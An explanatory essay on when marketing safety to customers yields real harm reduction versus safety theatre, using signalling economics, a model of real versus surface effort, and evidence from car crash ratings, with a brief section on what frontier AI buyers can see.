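# When selling safety to customers produces real safety and when it produces theatre

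## What it means to sell safety, and what counts as theatre

Companies in many industries use safety as a selling point. Customers can seldom check the claim, so they rely on a rating, a seal, a label or the seller's reputation, and a seller can improve any of these with or without making the product less dangerous. The results vary widely, as two American examples show. Carmakers advertise the Top Safety Pick award, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers set up, gives to cars that do well in its crash tests. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, found a lower risk of death in real crashes among cars with the award. Websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe to reassure visitors, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that sites with the seal were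 more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

### Real safety and safety theatre

Real safety means that a product causes less harm, or is less likely to cause harm, when people use it outside a test. A car that protected a crash-test dummy but not a driver on the road would earn a high score without providing real safety. Safety theatre is effort that makes a product look safer without making it less harmful.

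The word "theatre" comes from the American security writer Bruce Schneier, who dates his coining of "security theater" to 2003, when fear of terrorism was high in the United States (*Entries Tagged "security theater"*, a collection of his blog posts). The phrase covers measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of guards who check photo identification in office lobbies, although nobody has explained how a photo card would stop an attacker. Another example is the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in US airports in the months after the September 2001 attacks.

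Schneier was writing about politicians and a frightened public, but his explanation of what causes security theatre also applies to sellers and customers. The defences he credits with stopping attacks, such as intelligence work and investigation, are largely invisible, while a guard at a checkpoint looks good on television. Similarly, customers in a showroom cannot see that a carmaker has strengthened a door frame. The carmaker needs something visible to show them, and a competitor may be able to offer the same visible feature without the stronger door.

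The paired electronic bracelets that hospitals fit on newborn babies and their mothers are a borderline case, because strangers almost never abduct babies from hospitals. Schneier and his co-author John Kelsey argued in 2025 that the bracelets make sense as a way to calm new mothers' fears, and that this reassurance can be worth having. The bracelets are still theatre if the hospital presents them as protection and they prevent almost no abductions.

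A safety measure can be real even if people can cheat it, as long as it reduces harm. Anyone could forge the paper vaccination cards used during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Schneier defended them in 2022 because broad compliance can slow an epidemic even if a few people cheat.

Theatre does not require dishonesty either. Schneier and Kelsey describe staff who follow an outdated security rule because persuading the boss to drop it would be harder. They also describe organisations that need to show a judge or regulator that they did all they could. The people involved may believe the measure works, or may never have had a reason to ask whether it does.

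### Why buyers cannot judge safety for themselves

Economists classify the qualities of a product by when, if ever, the buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search qualities before purchase, but experience qualities only through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. A review of food labelling by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (USDA ERS) gives the example of canned tuna. People who have eaten the tuna know how it tasted but not whether the fishing boat harmed dolphins.

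A few safety features are search qualities, such as a child-resistant cap, which a parent can see on a medicine bottle. But most of what people mean by safety is a credence quality, largely because serious harm is rare. Even among vehicles in two-car collisions, only about one in 900 had a death in the Texas police records that Duong and Scott used. A driver who has gone ten years without a crash has therefore learned very little about how the car would perform in one.

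Buyers who are harmed often cannot trace the harm to its source. A diner who falls ill may have eaten in four places that week, and a person whose inbox fills with spam has probably given the address to dozens of websites. Learning from experience also means suffering the injury that the buyer wanted to avoid. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has noted that personal experience works best for judging cheap, frequently bought goods with no hidden health or safety risks.

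Warranties solve part of the problem. As USDA ERS points out, a car dealer can guarantee a car against particular breakdowns, and a sceptical buyer can take a refusal as a sign of low quality. This works because the owner notices a breakdown and can bring the car back. A warranty helps much less with an illness that appears twenty years later, or with an injury to somebody who never dealt with the seller.

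### The chain from demand to less harm

Since buyers cannot see safety directly, their willingness to pay for it reduces harm only if five things hold in sequence:

1. Buyers care about safety.
2. They see a signal of it.
3. The signal tracks real effort.
4. Sellers respond to the demand.
5. Harm falls.

**Many buyers care about safety.** Duong and Scott estimate that the crash award raises demand for a car model by about 11%, although some of that probably comes from the extra advertising that follows an award. Demand fails when the danger is third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither bought nor chose the product. A buyer thinking only of personal safety has no reason to pay to reduce that harm, and may even pay for a product that increases it, such as a heavier car, which protects the people inside it but raises the risk for people in the other car.

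A safety signal is anything a customer can see and take as evidence of safety, such as a rating, seal, label, report or public stance. According to one economic argument, sellers will supply honest signals unprompted. USDA ERS explains it with a closed box labelled "at least three oranges". A rational buyer assumes the box holds exactly three, because a seller with four would have said four and charged more. Buyers therefore treat silence as bad news, which gives every seller except the worst a reason to disclose. Competition also encourages disclosure. If one brand advertises that it is low in fat, a rival low in both fat and sodium will advertise both, and shoppers will start to wonder about brands that mention only one.

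The argument weakens when a whole category shares a flaw. Egg producers can't do much about the cholesterol in eggs, so none of them gains by mentioning it, and the warning has to come from sellers of other foods. Economists call the expected cascade of disclosure "unraveling", and one of the main subjects of *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) is why it so often fails to happen.

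**The signal tracks real effort.** Real effort is spending that reduces harm. A signal that is to guide buyers towards it has to meet a minimum condition, which Edelman derives from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let *t* mean that a seller is trustworthy and *s* that the seller has the seal. The seal should raise a rational buyer's confidence only if P(*t*|*s*) > P(*t*), and this is true exactly when

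P(*s*|*t*) > P(*s*|not *t*).

In words, trustworthy sellers must hold the seal at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones.

Suppose 90 sellers in 100 are trustworthy. If half the good sellers and half the bad ones get the seal, 45 of the 50 holders are trustworthy, which is still 90%, so the buyer learns nothing from it. If the same 45 good sellers get it along with only one bad one, 98% of holders are trustworthy. But the bad sellers may want the seal more, since they have more to hide. If all ten of them get it along with the 45 good ones, only 82% of holders are trustworthy, and a buyer would do better to choose a seller without the seal.

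Edelman explains that a misleading seal may survive because some buyers learn slowly and others never learn. The slow learners go on trusting the seal because good companies held it in its early years. If there are enough of these buyers, the seal stays profitable for the companies that display it and for the body that issues it.

Carmakers adapt to what safety testers ask for. IIHS reported that more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested already met one of its standards for crash-prevention technology. But a seller's response can go wrong if raising the score is cheaper than reducing the danger. Surface effort is spending that raises only the score or the appearance of safety. Outsiders can find it very hard to distinguish surface effort from real effort, because both produce the same higher rating.

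Honest signals and real improvements can still fail to reduce harm if people change their behaviour. Drivers who feel better protected may drive faster, which economists call risk compensation. Accurate information can also increase harm. Duong and Scott cite a 2022 finding by Hall and Madsen that public displays of recent accident statistics raised crash rates.

Only outcome data (records of actual deaths, illnesses, leaks or incidents) can show whether harm has fallen. Such data can be used to judge a credence quality that no single buyer could judge, because a whole country's crashes may reveal a pattern that one driver would not see. For example, IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports that, among cars with side airbags, drivers of models with the top rating were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of models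 with the lowest rating, after adjusting for the driver's age and gender and the car's type and weight.

### Four kinds of safety signal

Who examines the product and who pays for the examination both affect how closely a safety signal is likely to track real effort.

| Kind of signal | Who examines the product | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | A tester that the seller does not hire | The tester or its backers | Top Safety Pick |
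| Public grade | Government inspectors | Mainly the public | Hygiene grade in a restaurant window |
| Seal paid for by the seller | A certifier | The seller | TRUSTe privacy seal |
| Self-declared label | The seller | The seller | Privacy label in an app store |

A certifier examines a seller and issues a seal or report that buyers rely on. Certifiers vary greatly in how thoroughly they examine sellers, and one that is funded by sellers' fees loses income whenever it turns a seller away. A self-declared label is filled in by the seller without a certifier, and nobody else routinely checks it before the public sees it.

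The categories overlap. The US government's road-safety agency crash-tests cars itself and publishes star ratings, so the ratings are both an independent test and a public grade. The table also leaves out whether anyone later compares the signal with outcome data, which matters in all four rows. An independent tester that never makes this comparison may spend decades measuring the wrong thing. A self-declared label could be quite reliable if sellers knew that someone would check it against real incidents and publish the result.

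### Who buys frontier AI, and what they see

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. These companies sell to consumers, businesses and governments, and a growing share of their revenue comes from businesses. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, consumers brought in about 60% of revenue at the start of 2026 and businesses about 40%. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses brought in most of the revenue by August. These figures come from a CNBC report relayed in Chinese by IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

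A consumer choosing a chatbot can judge it by the brand, the company's public stance on safety, news of incidents and the self-declared privacy label in the app store. Business customers commonly ask for an auditor's report on how the seller protects data. The seller commissions and pays for that report, so it resembles the privacy seal, though the buyer is usually better able to understand it.

AI companies sell most access to their models as cloud services. US federal agencies that buy such services look for approval from a government programme called FedRAMP, but that approval can be a weaker sign of security than it looks. According to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which Schneier quotes, FedRAMP's reviewers found the security documents for one of Microsoft's government cloud products so thin that they could not vouch for it. The programme approved the product anyway,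 with a notice warning agencies of the reviewers' doubts.

Auditors' reports and FedRAMP approvals mainly cover the security of systems and data. A model whose data is very well protected could still give dangerous help to a stranger. To judge that kind of risk, buyers depend mostly on what AI companies publish about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document describing how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such risk management is voluntary, and although some companies bring in outside testers, the frameworks themselves are closer to a company's own claims than to independent test results.

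## How sellers divide effort between real safety and a good score

A carmaker can raise its crash rating by strengthening the whole body of the car or only the parts that the test hits. Its choice depends on what each option costs, how many points each earns and how much buyers will pay for a point. Economists have studied versions of this problem since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars.

### When buyers know only the average

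Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered a market where sellers know the quality of their own goods and buyers know only the average. In one example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, and the market disappears.

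In the example, the quality of each car is fixed, but the same reasoning discourages sellers from improving their products. If buyers judge every seller by the average, a company that makes a safer product raises that average slightly, and most of the benefit goes to its competitors. If it spends less on safety instead, it keeps all the savings and its competitors bear most of the loss. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and professional licences, which help buyers tell sellers apart.

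### Why a signal has to cost bad sellers more

A good seller can stand out by doing something that bad sellers won't copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as the example. Some job applicants will produce 1 for the employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

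Reaching the required level therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. The less productive applicants won't do it if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will as long as *y*\* is below 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, either all of them would get it or none would, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Edelman held that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sellers hold it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. Spence explained when sellers' own choices will produce that pattern. A crash test can produce it if the maker of a flimsy car would have to rebuild the car at great expense to pass, but a seal cannot if any website can get it by filling in the same form and paying the same fee.

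Education makes nobody more productive in Spence's example. A safety signal could likewise be perfectly accurate without making any product safer, although harm would still fall if buyers moved to the safer sellers. The employer could also raise the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 and learn nothing new about applicants, while the better ones paid for the extra schooling. A safety standard that gets stricter every year can similarly add costs without giving buyers any new information.

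### Why good sellers disclose, and when they stop

USDA ERS used the example of a box of oranges to explain why honest sellers might disclose everything unprompted. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once. The monopolist is allowed to be vague about its product but not to lie, and it still does best by telling the whole truth.

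This result holds only if buyers can easily check a seller's statement after the sale. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a patient has no easy way to check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a bad doctor can make the same claim. Similarly, a buyer can check that a car has eight airbags more easily than that it is safe. Where buyers can't check a claim and a warranty can't take the place of checking, Akerlof's problem returns. Grossman adds that the result also fails when disclosure is expensive.

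Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but not misreport them. The result holds only if the buyer knows when a fact is missing. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

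Suppose a company runs 50 safety tests and advertises its best five results. Buyers who know about all 50 tests will allow for the selection, but buyers who think the company ran only five will mistake those results for the full record.

Real buyers are less sceptical than the ones in these models. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to an AI system from a pool that included bad ones. Without information about individual systems, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Akerlof's buyers would have refused to use a pool full of bad systems, but many participants kept delegating to it at a loss.

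Labels that showed each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped participants avoid bad systems, though the benefit shrank when most of the available systems were bad. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and made them truthful, so the experiment tested how people read incomplete information but not what sellers would choose to reveal.

### Reputation as something to lose

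A seller that could cheat today may stay honest to keep its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, pointed out that this incentive disappears at an ordinary competitive price, because a seller that only just covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. To keep it honest, buyers have to pay a premium above cost, which the seller will forfeit if it cheats.

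Let *H* be what an honest seller earns above its costs each year, *K* what a cheat earns in a year, and *i* the interest rate. If buyers discover the cheating after one year and never return, the seller stays honest as long as

*H*/*i* > *K*/(1 + *i*).

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays only if *K* is more than 21 times *H*. A seller earning $1 million a year above its costs would not cheat for less than $21 million.

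Klein and Leffler assume that buyers discover the true quality after a single purchase and that the news reaches everyone. For a credence quality such as safety, exposure may take decades. Suppose that buyers have only a probability *d* of discovering the cheating in any year. The seller can then go on collecting *K* until they do, and it stays honest only if

*K* < *H*(*i* + *d*)/*i*.

When *d* is 1, the limit is 21 times *H*, as before. When *d* is 0.01, the limit drops to 1.2 times *H*, so the seller will cheat if doing so raises its yearly earnings by more than 20%. Reputation therefore protects buyers much better against cars that won't start than against cars that fail in a rare kind of crash. Outcome data can strengthen this protection by making cheating more likely to be exposed.

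Klein and Leffler also explain why heavy advertising can be evidence of quality even when the adverts contain no information. A company that has spent a lot on its brand loses the value of that spending if customers leave. But this evidence is weak too if customers are unlikely ever to find out that quality is poor.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Even an honest score covers only some of what makes a product safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. They discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics feared they would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Some teachers might even raise scores without teaching the basic skills. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South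 Carolina, was caught giving her classes the answers to questions on a statewide test.

A bigger reward for the measured task pulls effort away from the unmeasured one if the two compete for the same time and attention. If doing one task doesn't affect how hard the other is, the employer can reward one without harming the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive. A builder chasing the bonus would neglect the careful work that the homeowner cannot measure. The fixed wage works in their model only because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus. Customers who ignored safety scores would likewise be relying on companies to do some safety work without being rewarded for it.

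### A seller with two kinds of effort

A small model shows how the same reasoning applies to a safety score. A seller chooses an amount of real effort *r* and an amount of surface effort *s*. Its score is

α*r* + β*s*,

where α is the number of points that a unit of real effort earns and β is the number that a unit of surface effort earns. Buyers pay *w* for each point. Better checking lowers β. For example, a tester might vary the test without warning, so that a seller gains less from preparing for one version of it.

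Let *w* be 8 and let α and β both be 1. Suppose first that the two efforts have separate costs, 2*r*² and *s*²/2, perhaps because different departments do the work. The seller's profit is

8(*r* + *s*) − 2*r*² − *s*²/2.

The marginal cost is 4*r* for real effort and *s* for surface effort. Each unit of either brings in 8, so the seller increases both until their marginal costs reach 8, at *r* = 2 and *s* = 8. The score is then 10, but only a fifth of it is real, and the seller has spent 8 on real effort and 32 on surface effort.

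If better checking cuts β to 0.25, a unit of surface effort brings in only 2, so the seller reduces *s* to 2, which adds half a point to the score. The score drops from 10 to 2.5, and four fifths of it now comes from real effort. But *r* is still 2, so the product is no safer than before. With separate costs, real effort is always *w*α/4, which does not depend on β. The tester has produced a more accurate score and saved the seller some wasted money. To increase real effort, buyers would have to pay more per point, or the tester would have to find a measure that gives real effort more points.

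Suppose instead that both kinds of effort come out of one budget, perhaps because the same engineers do both, and that the cost is (*r* + *s*)²/2. An hour of engineering now costs the same whichever way the seller uses it, so the seller puts every hour into the kind of effort that earns more points. At β = 0.8 it chooses *r* = 8 and *s* = 0, and scores 8. At β = 1.2 it chooses *r* = 0 and *s* = 9.6, and gets a higher score, about 11.5, even though it has done nothing for safety.

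A small change in checking can reverse the result because the seller chooses whichever kind of effort earns more, however small the difference. If β is 0.99, all the effort is real. If the seller then finds a trick that raises β to 1.01, real effort falls from 8 to zero, while the score rises from 8 to about 8.2. Buyers watching the score would think the product had become a little safer. Conversely, a tester could work for years to lower β from 3 to 1.1 without producing any real effort, and then get a lot of it from one more small improvement.

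Most companies probably fall between these extremes, with some staff who can do either kind of work and others who cannot. Adding a term *rs*/2 to the separate costs makes each kind of effort somewhat more expensive when the seller does more of the other. As better checking lowers β from 1 to 0.25, real effort then rises from about 1.1 to about 1.9, without a sudden jump.

### When buyers learn that scores are inflated

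So far buyers have paid 8 per point, whatever the points were worth. Suppose they paid 8 because a unit of real effort is worth 8 to them and they assumed every point was real. They then learn, from a scandal or by comparing scores with outcome data, how much of the score is real on average, and they lower the price they pay per point to match.

With separate costs and β = 1, only a fifth of the score is real, so *w* falls from 8 to 1.6. The seller then cuts surface effort from 8 to 1.6 and real effort from 2 to 0.4. Buyers no longer overpay, but the product has become more dangerous. A fifth of the new score is still real, so buyers have no reason to change the price again.

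| Costs | β | Real effort while buyers trust the score | Price per point after they learn | Real effort after they learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Separate | 0.25 | 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| One budget | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One budget | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under separate costs, better checking made no difference to real effort when buyers trusted every point of the score. If buyers know how much of the score is real, the same improvement raises real effort from 0.4 to 1.6, because they will pay more for a point they can believe. So a tester may need to convince buyers that the checks have improved before sellers have a reason to make safer products.

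Inflated scores also hurt sellers that did not inflate theirs. Suppose all sellers have a single budget, and half are good at gaming the test (β = 1.2) and half are not (β = 0.8). If buyers cannot tell the two groups apart and pay according to the average, the price settles at about 3.3 per point, and the honest sellers cut their real effort from 8 to 3.3. This is Akerlof's problem again, except that buyers now see a score.

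In that market, sellers who game the score have the higher scores, so a buyer who understood this would distrust a very high score. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models a related market in which sellers can pay to raise their displayed rating and buyers see only that rating. Each seller's quality is fixed in that model, so spending on the rating cannot reduce spending on quality the way it does here.

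### What the model leaves out

Sellers have reasons to make products safe besides a good score, including the law, the fear of lawsuits and the consciences of their staff. A result of *r* = 0 means only that the score gives the seller no reason to make a real effort.

The model also has only one kind of real effort, and all of it counts equally toward the score. An actual test may give points for work on one danger and miss a worse one, so a seller could earn every point honestly and still leave the worse danger in place. The model also doesn't convert effort into injuries prevented, so we can't tell from it whether raising effort from 0.4 to 1.6 would save many lives or few.

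In practice β changes, because sellers look for new ways to raise their scores and testers respond by changing the test. The model also assumes that sellers know which of their efforts are real, but people can sincerely believe in a measure that does nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two of the factors that distort companies' decisions about safety: overconfidence, and a company's knowledge that it lacks the assets to pay for all the harm it might cause.

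Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that market pressure encourages care most when the risks are small or come from the product itself, and does less to prevent other kinds of catastrophic accidents. In the model, *w* includes only what buyers will pay, so it leaves out harm to anyone else unless buyers care about it.

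## Car crash ratings: tests the seller does not run

Carmakers do not control the testers who issue crash ratings. Researchers can also compare the ratings with police records of real crashes to see whether cars with better scores protect people better. Few other safety signals have both advantages. Even so, some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that was hit in a test, and on several tests almost every new car now gets the top rating.

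### How a crash becomes a rating

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US government's road-safety agency, began its ratings programme with frontal crash tests in 1979. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), it later added side impacts, rollover ratings and, in 2011, a sideways collision with a pole. Public money pays for the programme. NHTSA buys the cars from dealers, as IIHS does, so a carmaker cannot supply a specially strengthened one. The tests are expensive, and NHTSA crashes only some models each year. Duong and Scott report that it picked 37 for model year 2025, giving priority to models it expected to sell well or that had changed a lot. NHTSA combines each car's results into a single score, where lower is safer, and gives five stars to cars that score 0.675 or less.

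Three insurance associations, which together represented 80% of the US car insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959, and insurers still fund it. Insurers pay out less when crashes kill and injure fewer people, so they have a financial reason to want ratings that track real danger. Unlike a certifier funded by sellers' fees, IIHS loses no income when it rates a car poor.

One of its tests imitates a car clipping a tree or a utility pole. In this small overlap test, described in IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. The barrier often misses the car's main front beams, so the structure around the driver has to withstand much of the force. Engineers measure how far the crash pushes that structure inwards and what happens to a dummy's head, neck, chest and legs.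 They also judge how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. IIHS then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

A Top Safety Pick depends on up to eight such results, and IIHS revises the requirements from year to year. From model year 2015 to 2019, it always required a good rating in four tests: moderate overlap front, side, roof strength and head restraints. The minimum results for the other four, as listed by Duong and Scott, changed as follows.

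| Model year | Small overlap, driver's side | Small overlap, passenger's side | Headlights | Front crash prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Acceptable | None | None | None |
| 2016 | Good | None | None | Basic |
| 2017 | Good | None | None | Advanced |
| 2018 | Good | None | Acceptable | Advanced |
| 2019 | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable | Advanced |

Euro NCAP, a European programme that began in 1996, also awards stars. Its members, which include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, sponsor tests, and carmakers can also pay to have their own models tested. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) describes the early scoring. A car could earn up to 16 points in the frontal test and 18 in the side test. The boundaries between stars were at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points, so a car with 25 points got four stars. The points indicated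 how far a carmaker had adopted the best known designs, but Lie and Tingvall warn that the points could not be used to predict how an individual model would do on the road.

### Whether safety sells

For decades many people in the car industry believed that buyers would not pay for safety, and they cited Ford's 1956 models as proof. In *Seat Belts*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) checked this belief against the sales record.

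Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that would give way slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror with less dangerous glass. Buyers could add seat belts and interior padding. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety. But Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's managers told the public relations department to play safety down and promote performance and styling.

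The sales figures give little support to the idea that safety had put buyers off. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, even though Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly done so. The figures don't prove that the campaign helped, either, because Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after it went back to advertising style and speed.

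Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because each buyer had to choose and pay for it. Ford said 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, although Ronan cites another count of 11% for belts. By comparison, 25% of buyers had ordered automatic transmission in its first year, and 4% had ordered power steering. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that suppliers used to making about 50 buckles a month had to supply 1,000 a day. General Motors, which owned Chevrolet and had said it would not offer belts, was offering them by late autumn 1955.

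But many of the belts on sale were bad. Early in 1956, Consumers Union, a group that tests products for buyers, tried 39 brands sold separately from new cars, and two thirds of them failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and webbing slipped. The failures included belts that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. Buyers could not have spotted the weak belts by looking, so some people who paid for safety got very little of it.

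### What an award adds to sales

A crash award's effect on sales is harder to measure, because a safe car may also be well made in other ways and might have sold well without the award. Duong and Scott address this by using the yearly changes in the award's requirements. A car with an acceptable rating on the driver's side could win a Top Safety Pick in 2015 but not in 2016. If cars with the same test results sell better in a year when those results earn the award, the award is a likely reason.

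Their main equation is

log *q* = β*T* + *R*Γ + φ + λ + ε.

Here *q* is the number of cars of one model sold in one city, and *T* is 1 if the model has the award and 0 if it does not. *R* records how the model did in each of the eight tests, and Γ holds the effects of those results on sales. φ covers lasting features of the model, λ covers anything that affects one carmaker's sales in one city in one year, and ε is chance. β is therefore the effect of the award among cars with the same crash results. (It has nothing to do with the β in the model of a seller with two kinds of effort.)

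Using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, Duong and Scott estimate β at 0.11, which means the award would raise a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to an increase of more than 20%. As a check, they graded each car by the requirements of earlier years. Meeting those requirements made no clear difference to sales, as one would expect if buyers were responding to the current award.

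The 11% includes the effect of the advertising that follows an award. This hardly matters to a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a car, since it gets the extra sales either way. But it suggests that a rating may have much less effect when no seller wants to publicise it.

A survey for IIHS supports this. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports interviews with managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealers after IIHS published results for small SUVs. The Subaru Forester had done well, and the Jeep Patriot had received the lowest rating. Subaru dealers who gave figures sold 14% more Foresters in the week after the announcement than in the week before, while Jeep dealers sold only 2% fewer Patriots. Two weeks of dealers' own figures are weak evidence. But the theory of disclosure assumes that buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news,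 and most Patriot buyers seem not to have noticed the silence.

### Whether better scores mean fewer deaths

IIHS compared driver deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 with the cars' small overlap ratings, adjusting for the type and weight of the car and for who was driving. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers were 12% less likely to die in cars rated good, 11% less likely in cars rated acceptable and 5% less likely in cars rated marginal. From model year 2016, a Top Safety Pick needed a good rating instead of an acceptable one, but the difference between those ratings had almost no effect on deaths in frontal crashes as a whole.

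It may have made more difference in the crashes that the test imitates. US federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the 12% covers all frontal crashes. In earlier IIHS research, small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If the whole benefit came from small overlap crashes, the risk of death in them would have fallen by nearly half. This is a rough calculation, because a carmaker that redesigns a car for one test may also improve it in other ways.

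Swedish researchers compare the two cars in the same collision, which helps them allow for how severe each crash was. They count the crashes that injured both drivers (*x*₁), only the driver of the rated car (*x*₂) and only the driver of the other car (*x*₃). The relative risk in the rated car is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂)/(*x*₁ + *x*₃).

Lie and Tingvall found that the relative risk of severe or fatal injury was 0.61 in cars with three Euro NCAP stars and 0.92 in cars with two. After adjusting for weight, they found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference in minor injuries.

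In later Swedish data, the risk of any injury was 10% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of a fatal injury was 68% lower, with a margin of 32 points either way. *Developments in car crash safety*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues covering more than 200,000 two-car crashes, puts the reduction in fatal risk at 40%, with a margin of 16 points. The two ranges overlap, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the stars have become less informative.

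Crash tests imitate severe collisions, which may be why the stars predict deaths better than minor injuries. This concerned Lie and Tingvall in 2002, because neck injuries that police class as minor can cause lasting harm. In 2009 Euro NCAP added a test for rear-end crashes, a common cause of such injuries. Kullgren and colleagues found that the risk of permanent impairment was 42% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

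### Who drives the safer cars

All these comparisons could be misleading if different kinds of people drive the safer cars. Cautious drivers may choose cars with high ratings, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they are. Drivers who feel well protected may also take more risks, which would have the opposite effect.

David Harless and George Hoffer of Virginia Commonwealth University dealt with this by comparing different test results within the same line of vehicle, which probably attracts similar drivers from year to year. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), the university's summary of their work, reports that passenger cars from model years 1987 to 2001 with better NHTSA ratings had lower driver death rates. Among trucks, however, drivers died less often on average in those with the worst possible rating than in those with the best. Harless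 and Hoffer also found a mismatch between IIHS ratings and truck deaths, but urged caution because IIHS had tested few lines of truck.

Duong and Scott suspected that drivers of award-winning cars have more dangerous crashes. To correct for this, they predicted each car's award from its eight test results, which they assume buyers pay less attention to than the award. They then compared the predicted awards with deaths in two-car collisions in Texas. In their text, they report that a Top Safety Pick reduces the risk of death by 0.18 percentage points from a baseline of 0.11%. They call this a 160% reduction, which cannot be right because no risk can fall by more than 100%.

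A misplaced decimal point would explain it. Duong and Scott divided the award variable by 100 before estimating its coefficient, which came out at −0.01833. The risk of death in a car with the award is therefore lower by 0.0001833, or about 0.018 percentage points, and they use this smaller number in a later calculation. On this reading, the risk is about a sixth lower in award-winning cars.

The raw counts are also consistent with the smaller estimate. Award-winning cars had 426 deaths in 354,407 crashes (0.120%), and other cars had 516 in 392,157 (0.132%). A reduction of a sixth is broadly in line with the 12% that IIHS found for its small overlap test, although the margin of error around that sixth runs from about 1% to more than 30%.

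### Strengthening the side that the test hits

When IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, only about 10% of the vehicles it tested got a good rating, and 40% were poor. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 carmakers had responded with structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then got a good rating. But IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many carry no passenger. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

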